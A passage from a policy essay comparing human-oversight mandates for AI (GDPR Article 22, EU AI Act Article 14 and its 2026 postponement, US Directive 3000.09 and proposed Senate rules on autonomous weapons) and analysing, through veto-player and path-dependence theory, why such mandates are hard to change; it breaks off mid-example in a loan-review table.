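|---|---|---|
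| What triggers the rule | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A high-risk intended purpose |
| Who has the duty | Whoever makes the decision | The seller designs the tool for oversight; the employer assigns the overseer |
| Effect of a recruiter who really decides | The employer's decision falls outside the rule | None |
| What a rejected applicant gets | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest, where the decision rests on consent or a contract | Notice that the employer uses the tool |
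| Start date | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

The duty to give notice could lead more applicants to invoke Article 22. The employer must also tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace.

The AI Act and the GDPR overlap most in what they expect of the reviewer. Data protection regulators already look for authority and competence, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires both. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer of the Université Grenoble Alpes suggests that organisations planning for the AI Act draw on the GDPR's rule on human intervention. But complying with one law does not guarantee complying with the other. A recruiter may supervise a hiring tool as a whole but be too busy to reconsider individual cases, or may reconsider individual cases without noticing that the tool has begun to reject too many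 older applicants.

### The missing standards

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop button must work, or how to test whether an overseer has understood the system. Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, translate the legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

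In May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The European Files reports that the request covered ten subjects, including human oversight. The work fell behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary.

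Even with the shortcut, progress was uneven. The first major draft, on quality management, was out for enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a committee meeting in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, where the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards. In July 2026, Parliament and Council still cited the lack of standards as a reason for delay. The Commission's FAQ lists human oversight among the standards under development.

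### Postponed before it applied

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, during the Copenhagen meeting. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that industry and member states had complained that, without the standards, companies could not tell how to demonstrate compliance. Some experts and members of the European Parliament told Euronews (2025) that they regretted the retreat from rules that were only a year old.

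The Commission proposed that the duties apply within six or twelve months of its confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament and Council both rejected this condition and chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 16 months later than originally planned, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, 12 months later.

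The European Parliament and Council justified the new dates by citing late standards, late national authorities and the risk of much higher costs. Those reasons explain a delay, but the dates were probably fixed for predictability. A company could not have planned for a date that depended on a future Commission decision, which would itself have depended on committees that were already late. However, the fixed dates may arrive before the standards do. In a recital, the Parliament and Council tell the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. Recitals are not binding, though, and legislators could face the same complaints in 2027.

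The rejected plan would have tied a human-oversight mandate to a factual finding about whether standards were ready. Because that finding did not concern the reliability of AI, the plan's rejection is weak evidence of whether legislators would accept a reliability test. It does suggest one objection to such a test, which is that companies and regulators would again not know in advance when the rules would change.

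Parliament voted for the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the regulation's publication date as 24 July. The regulation amends Articles 11 and 17 but none of the high-risk requirements between them, so Article 14 keeps its 2024 wording. The Commission's consolidated text also shows no change to Article 14. Article 26 is unchanged too.

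Some of the provisions around Article 14 did change:

- Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Machinery moved to the part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.
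- The Commission can limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.
- Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the necessary training.

The legislators said they did not mean to reduce the level of protection. Article 14 survived the revision word for word, but this is only modest evidence that it is durable, because nobody had yet borne the cost of complying with it. Because of the delay, regulators will also have no record of how the duty works in practice until 2028 at the earliest.

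Even after the new start date, the Act will not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. The amended rules extend this exemption to every unit of the same type and model. If the seller of the hiring tool makes its first lawful sale in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. Software companies revise their products often, so few may stay exempt for long, but the rule gives them a reason to put off significant changes, including ones that would make a tool safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

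## Directive 3000.09: human judgment over the use of force

The US military has had a rule on human judgment over weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, while no company has yet had to comply with Article 14. The directive is easier to change than either EU rule because the Defense Department wrote it for itself. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite, and five days later a Senate committee finished a bill that would put much of the existing version into statute. By early December neither effort had produced a visible result.

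### What counts as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

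The semi-autonomous category is broad. The weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. A homing missile that locks on only after launch also qualifies if crews fire it so that only chosen targets are likely to be in view when its seeker switches on.

Just Security gives an example that tests the boundary. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. But the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, so the drones would have to search the area for them one by one. The directive's glossary excludes general classes of target and particular models of tank from that term, so drones that attack any tank of the right type are selecting targets themselves.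 Drones that hunt only for members of the original formation are harder to classify. If their attacks violated the law of war, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the first attack was responsible.

The label matters because semi-autonomous weapons don't have to go through the directive's most demanding review. A commander can't avoid that review by giving a weapon more autonomy later. For example, commanders who wanted Anduril's Altius drone to attack without waiting for an operator's decision would first need the senior approvals for an autonomous weapon, unless the new use fell under an exemption.

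### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The department has never formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

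The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though news reports have often said it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in department policy, and the revised directive doesn't use it either. A commander who deploys a weapon that then finds its own targets must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

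Much of the directive concerns reliability. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must show its status and make clear how to switch functions on and off. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After software changes, the weapon must be tested again to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

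The directive sets no maximum failure rate for weapons. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than eliminating them.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

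Before development, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that adequate testing is planned. Before fielding, they check whether testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, whether operators understand its limits, and whether someone will monitor it for changes in its data or surroundings. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions or targets, it must go through both reviews again.

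Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

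The last three exemptions cover attacks on equipment, not people. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself under an operator's supervision therefore needs no senior review, but a gun that selects and shoots intruders at a base does. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and pass their tests.

Other things fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion now matters a great deal because it would seem to cover an AI model that suggests targets to officers, even if they accept most of its suggestions. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. CSIS wants the department to treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

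Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The testing duties and the requirement of human judgment still apply. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are in practice, or what share of weapons pass them. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", but DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

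Even so, evidence of a system's performance affects the human role more directly under Directive 3000.09 than under the EU rules. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act apply however well a system performs. Under the directive, a weapon that does well enough in testing can be approved to select its own targets, which reduces the human role for that weapon without any change to the rule.

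### The 2012 and 2023 versions

The department began to reconsider the directive as its tenth anniversary approached. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* quotes Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, as saying that there were "conversations that are ongoing about the directive". He also thought its fundamental approach was still sound.

The new version came out in January 2023 and ran to 24 pages, up from 15. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) quotes Horowitz as saying that one aim was a common understanding, inside and outside the Pentagon, of what the directive meant. A second Breaking Defense article lists the main additions as ethical principles for AI, a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group to help officials through the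 process. Experts consulted for that article saw no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) also found more clarification than change. The department's own announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core as unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment.

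The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, refers to a "human operator". The 2023 definition omits the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

After a decade of rapid progress in AI, the department explained its rule at greater length but barely changed what it required. This is weak evidence of inertia, because a requirement for "appropriate" judgment can accommodate much better machines without amendment. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to be adaptable to new technologies.

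### What Congress had already required

The 2023 revision needed only the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, and no vote in Congress.

Congress has since used the annual National Defense Authorization Act to keep itself informed. The act for fiscal year 2024 required notice of changes to the directive, and the next two acts added the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons and the notice of waivers. None of these provisions limits what the department may decide, but they make it harder to loosen the rule without the defense committees knowing.

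According to LawAI, a research institute, the 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, and a committee of senior officials to work on policy for advanced AI.

### From the January memo to the Senate bill

In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and told it to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

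The dispute with Anthropic followed in February and March. The company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded with measures that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, which lets the department field a fully autonomous weapon after two reviews. The dispute was therefore about a limit set by a supplier, and the department could have won it completely without changing its own policy.

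In NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions can last at most a year.

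Only one sentence of the memorandum concerns Directive 3000.09. That sentence sets the 90-day deadline and the yearly review. It also requires that the update ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that the update fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy favours both faster deployment and controllable AI, defined there as AI that people can monitor and correct. The memorandum does not order the department to drop the senior reviews or the requirement of human judgment.

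Critics nonetheless expected a loosening. EPIC, a privacy group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). On 12 June, Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers within two weeks. The senator feared that a hurried update would lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw access to their bases or airspace. Adversaries could also cause such incidents deliberately by manipulating weapons that the US had fielded too quickly. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Gallego did not ask whether a machine should ever decide to kill, so good enough testing and safeguards could in principle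 address most of the senator's concerns.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already finished its draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill on military AI on 2 June, and several colleagues, nearly all Democrats, introduced others at about the same time. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. On military AI, the committee's draft mostly followed a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted that text.

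The draft would write the department's review process and human-judgment requirement into law. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase that Small Wars Journal (2026) traces to a measure from Senator Mark Kelly. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The law would thus cover both uses that Anthropic had refused to allow, although fully autonomous weapons would remain legal.

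NOTUS points out that the draft does not explain what human judgment would look like. A bill text on Coons's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) goes a little further by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and level 2 covers those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk.

The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and proposes a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the committee was not trying to keep these weapons out of the military.

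The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June, the day Trump signed his memorandum. It would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues as the Senate version, but would leave far more to the department's discretion. Unlike the Senate version, it would also let the department rewrite the rule later without a vote in Congress.

### Where the directive and the bill stand

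The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December. The notice that the department must give the defense committees need not be public, so the department could have revised the directive without publishing it.

The department has been quicker to plan the use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command start work by 1 October. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

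Congress has had difficulty advancing the defense bill this year. On 30 June the House voted down, by 224 to 198, the terms for debating it, which would also have attached a bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, according to a later Congressional Research Service update. In the Senate, a motion to move towards debating the committee's bill received 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) shows a further procedural step on 27 July.

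Lobbyists thought in the autumn that the text could still change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both committees in October. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number. The act was apparently still unfinished at the start of December.

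That would be late but not unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* shows that the previous year's act passed the House on 10 December and the Senate on 17 December, and that Trump signed it the next day. Negotiators had settled the final text without a formal conference between the two chambers. If they do this again in 2026, the human-judgment provisions could become law within weeks, or be dropped in favour of the House version.

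### Whether the threat of loosening produced the bill

These events suggest that an attempt to loosen a policy can provoke an attempt to make it law. The Arms Control Association likewise attributes the Senate's recent interest to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, and a Bloomberg Tax headline links the provisions to Anthropic. The draft's wording also fits this pattern. Instead of writing new, tighter limits, the committee took the department's own phrase and review process and tried to stop the department from dropping them. Legislators would be likely to do this if they were fairly content with the policy and afraid of losing it.

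NSPM-11 cannot have prompted Gillibrand's bill, which came three days before it, and Coons and Reed are unlikely to have drafted theirs in the three days after it. The January memo and the Anthropic dispute are more likely causes, but both were about suppliers' terms, not the directive. The bills may have clustered in early June partly because senators who want something in the annual defense act have good reason to propose it before the committee finishes its draft.

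Congress had also been adding duties since the act for fiscal year 2024, passed under President Biden, when nobody was threatening to weaken the directive. Senators may have had other motives too. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that Congress was responding to concern that the US would be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous weapons killed civilians and no human had clearly made the decision. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. That frustration might make legislators want more control over the department on many subjects.

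Fear of a looser policy therefore probably influenced the draft, and may explain why the committee went from asking for notice to writing the rule itself. But the pattern is incomplete, since no looser directive has appeared and the stricter statute has apparently not passed.

If the Senate text passed, it would protect the review procedure more than a fixed human role. "Appropriate" would remain flexible, and officials could still approve a well-tested weapon that chooses its own targets. Abolishing the reviews would become much harder, even if some class of weapon had performed so well for so long that reviewing each new model seemed pointless.

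### The nuclear-launch provision

One rule in the Senate draft has no such flexibility. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association describes the prohibition as categorical, so no test result would lift it.

This provision is also the clearest evidence that the draft was not just a reaction to the events of 2026. Three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck, sought such a ban in 2023. The disputes of 2026 may have helped get the ban into the committee's text.

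The ban covers the decision to launch, but not the use of AI to select targets for nuclear weapons, which Gillibrand's bill would have prohibited. A president could still make the final decision from a list of targets that software had drawn up, which raises the approval button problem again.

The ban on automated nuclear launch could outlast its reasons if it rests on a worry about malfunction, which better systems could weaken. They would not weaken the conviction that only an accountable person should start a nuclear war. In either case, few people would have much reason to seek repeal. The ban requires no extra staff and slows no routine work, because it applies to the use of nuclear weapons, which no president has ordered since 1945.

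## Why mandates are hard to change

The proposed ban on automated nuclear launch would be hard to undo because repeal would take an act of Congress and hardly anyone would press for one. The first obstacle is legal entrenchment, in which formal procedure protects a rule, and the second is political entrenchment, in which people's interests, habits and beliefs protect it. A rule can have one without the other. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, yet it barely changed the directive's requirements in a decade. The EU needed three institutions to agree before it could postpone Article 14 of the AI Act, and they agreed in just over seven months.

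### Counting the veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a rule can change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) used the idea to compare how easily political systems change policy. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. In a presidential system such as the United States, the president and the chambers of the legislature are veto players.

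| Rule | Who must agree to a change | Veto players |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR; Article 14 of the AI Act | The Commission, which must propose the change; the European Parliament; the Council | 3 |
| A US statute, including the Senate's draft on autonomous weapons if it passes | The House; the Senate; the president | 3 |
| Directive 3000.09 | The leadership of the Defense Department, under the president | 1 |

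The counts for the EU and the US are equal, but some of the bodies are harder to win over than others. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. Blocking a law on grounds of population takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy could not do it alone, but they could with one small ally. Any 13 states can also block a law, because only 14 would remain in favour. In certain fields, the treaties allow proposals from bodies other than the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, and the threshold for these rises to 20 states.

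A US bill needs a simple majority in each chamber to pass, but opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 of the 100 votes before the final vote. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The GDPR and the AI Act had to clear the Council's threshold when the EU adopted them, so the threshold alone does not make repeal harder than adoption was. But once a rule is law, a deadlock keeps it in place, so it can survive after losing the majority that passed it. Thirteen reluctant governments could have kept Article 14 out of EU law before the AI Act passed, and 13 governments that like it can now keep it in, even if the other 14 want to remove it.

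If Congress wrote Directive 3000.09 into statute, the directive would become entrenched in a stricter sense, because it would be harder to undo than it was to issue. One official issued it, but the House, the Senate and the president would all have to agree to repeal the statute.

A current attempt to amend the GDPR shows how veto players can weaken a reform. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law, promising savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). One change would take some data out of the GDPR's scope if companies had replaced people's names with codes. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and rejected a plan to let people refuse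 online tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website. Germany and France had opposed that plan, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, but three states are too few to block it, and together they have well under the 35% of the EU's population that blocking requires.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv already complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

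The changes to the AI Act began on the same day in November 2025, faced the same three veto players and became law in July 2026. The approaching August deadline for high-risk systems probably sped them up. The number of veto players therefore helps predict how difficult a change will be, but is much less useful for predicting how long it will take.

### What stands above ordinary law

Higher law may limit a legislature's power to repeal a mandate. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the EU treaties, which the member states can change only unanimously. Article 8 of the Charter protects personal data, requires fair processing and gives people access to data about them, but it does not mention automated decisions. The EU could therefore rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR without contradicting the Charter's wording, though the CJEU might strike down a version that left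 people unable to contest important decisions.

Convention 108+ is the data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. A 2018 protocol, which needs ratification by 38 states to take effect, adds a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is a weaker requirement than Article 22, because someone must consider the person's views but the wording does not plainly require a human to decide. States may also authorise such decisions by law if they provide safeguards.

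The French Constitutional Council, which reviews acts of parliament, set a more specific limit in June 2018. A new data protection act allowed public authorities to make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. Its challengers argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess each case, and that nobody could know in advance which rules a self-learning system would apply.

The Constitutional Council upheld the provision because the law attached conditions to it. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. People must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely solely on the algorithm to decide the appeal. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health records. The authority must control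 the system well enough to explain in detail how the system handled a person's case. The judges concluded that the authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

A more accurate system would still face this limit, because the limit concerns control and explanation. But it does not ban machine learning altogether. A system that learned from past cases and then stayed fixed, with officials approving each new version, might be allowed if those officials could explain its decisions. The ruling also let French authorities automate more than before. None of these three anchors expressly requires a human to make every important decision, so legislators could relax the present mandates considerably without violating them.

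### Legislatures cannot usually bind their successors

US constitutional doctrine forbids a legislature from passing a mandate that later legislatures cannot repeal. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, explain the doctrine with a ban on bicycles in a park. A legislature may pass the ban, but may not add a binding clause requiring a two-thirds majority to lift it. Ohio once "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and the Supreme Court held that this could not bind later legislatures.

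Posner and Vermeule think legislatures should be allowed to entrench laws. They argue that legislatures already shape their successors' choices by creating agencies and setting expiry dates, and that a power to entrench laws would make government promises more credible. Other scholars have defended the traditional rule against this. If Posner and Vermeule's view prevailed, Congress could pass a human-oversight statute that required a two-thirds vote to repeal. Congress cannot do so now, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains such a requirement.

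Most entrenchment therefore works without formal barriers. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this functional entrenchment. Politicians can make their choices last by passing policies that strengthen their allies, weaken their opponents or change how decisions are made. Levinson and Sachs also ask how to distinguish this from ordinary democratic politics. The question also applies to oversight rules, since a mandate may last simply because most people still want it.

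### Path dependence and policy feedback

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching becomes harder. He uses an urn holding one red ball and one black ball to illustrate how early accidents can settle the outcome. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After ten reds in a row the chance is 11/12, and one black draw then lowers it only to 11/13, or about 85%.

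A similar process in politics, called policy feedback, occurs when a policy changes people's skills, resources and expectations, and so changes the politics around it. Pierson argues that people make commitments based on existing rules, which makes those rules harder to abandon. Many data protection officers, lawyers and regulators have built careers on applying the GDPR, and few of them would gain from a simpler law. Regulators can also influence what a rule means. For example, they read Article 22 as a prohibition more than five years before the CJEU did.

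*Superstatutory Entrenchment* examines legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's theory of "superstatutes", which holds that some major US laws grow out of successful social movements and become durable together with the agencies that carry them out. The GDPR has such agencies, but no comparable mass movement produced it.

Politicians' short time horizons also make mandates hard to change, because a later minister may get the credit for relaxing one. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

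Governments can sometimes make everyone change at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, which he thinks a market would have struggled to bring about. He says such changes are easiest when switching takes little money or effort and the main difficulty is coordination. By that standard, many oversight mandates should be fairly easy to abandon. If the EU repealed Article 22, banks would not have to change anything, and those that valued their human reviewers could keep them. Path dependence probably protects these mandates more through opposition from people who would lose work or influence than through the difficulty of switching.

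### Who gains and who pays

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group whose members each have a lot at stake can defeat a much larger one. People benefit from a favourable law whether or not they lobbied for it, so members of a large group are tempted to leave the work to others.

Suppose a rule that people must review loan decisions costs 10 million borrowers €2 a year each, and that €20 million pays 400 reviewers €50,000 each. Each reviewer has 25,000 times as much at stake as a borrower, so the reviewers will follow a repeal bill closely, while most borrowers will never hear of it.

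But the bank pays the reviewers first and may not be able to pass on the whole cost, and it has lobbyists. Rudl reports that businesses welcomed the Commission's plans for deregulation, while trade unions, consumer organisations and civil society groups attacked them. Under Article 22, the interests are almost the reverse of those in the example. The people it protects are scattered and often do not know that software rejected them, whereas the credit agencies that must comply are few and well informed. Olson's logic implies that Article 22 will weaken over time. It is much better at explaining why a duty to staff a post would last, because the people who benefit hold the jobs and may belong to a union.

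Companies have little reason to lobby against a rule that nobody enforces. France's Defender of Rights (2025), an official who handles complaints against public bodies, receives relatively few about algorithms. People tend to complain about the outcome, because they cannot see how the authority reached it or whether software was involved. If an organisation expects no complaints, ignoring such a rule costs it less than campaigning for repeal. The survival of an unenforced mandate is therefore little evidence about whether mandates last when complying with them is expensive.

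### Compliance spending and technical standards

Money that a company has already spent on compliance is what economists call a sunk cost. Repeal will not bring it back, so it should not affect the company's view of repeal. Pierson thinks the term is misleading as an explanation of why policies last, because past investments often keep producing benefits.

Suppose a software company spends €1 million redesigning a hiring tool so that a recruiter can stop it and reverse its results. Removing those features would cost more money, and some customers may like them. The company may come to prefer the rule, because it also makes new competitors pay for similar features. But a supermarket chain that pays a recruiter €50,000 a year to watch the tool would save that sum every year if the rule were repealed. Spending on design may therefore help to entrench a mandate, while spending on staff creates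 a continuing reason to oppose it. The AI Act requires both, with design spending falling mostly on companies that develop AI systems and staff spending mostly on companies that use them.

Technical standards would make the money companies spend on designing for human oversight a larger obstacle to changing the mandate. Once a standard exists, companies will build products, train auditors and write contracts around it, and they will not want it to change often. The standard for Article 14 of the EU AI Act is still being prepared. Pierson argues that early events in a path-dependent process have larger effects than later ones, which implies that companies that want lighter duties should press for them at this stage. Industry did so, and the EU postponed the duties.

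Campaigning to reopen a law is risky, however, because legislators may also add to it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), which announces the June vote, says that the simplification keeps the law's main provisions. It also reports a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. ALFIE, a research project, says in *EU AI Act implementation* that the revision delays some duties and expands the restrictions on harmful uses. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gained time.

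### Copies in other countries

Repealing a mandate achieves less when other countries have copied it. A bank that must offer human review in several countries has to keep its reviewers and procedures even if one country drops the requirement.

The EU also gives other countries a reason to keep the rules they copied from the GDPR. The Commission can declare a country's data protection adequate, which allows companies to send personal data there from the EU without extra safeguards. A government that dropped a central GDPR right could put that status at risk.

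Countries that copy a mandate can still change their own version later, as the UK did when it replaced Article 22. A country that loosens its version may also give stricter countries evidence they lack about what happens when people are less involved.

### The evidence trap

A mandate can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would justify relaxing it. If a person must always decide, the records show only what the person and the system achieved together. A legislature considering whether to let the system decide alone therefore has no record of how the system would have performed by itself.

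Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. Software recommends a decision on each one, and a clerk makes the decision.

| Software's advice | Clerk's decision | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 560 | 28 |
| Approve | Refuse | 40 | Unknown |
| Refuse | Approve | 50 | 10 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 350 | Unknown |

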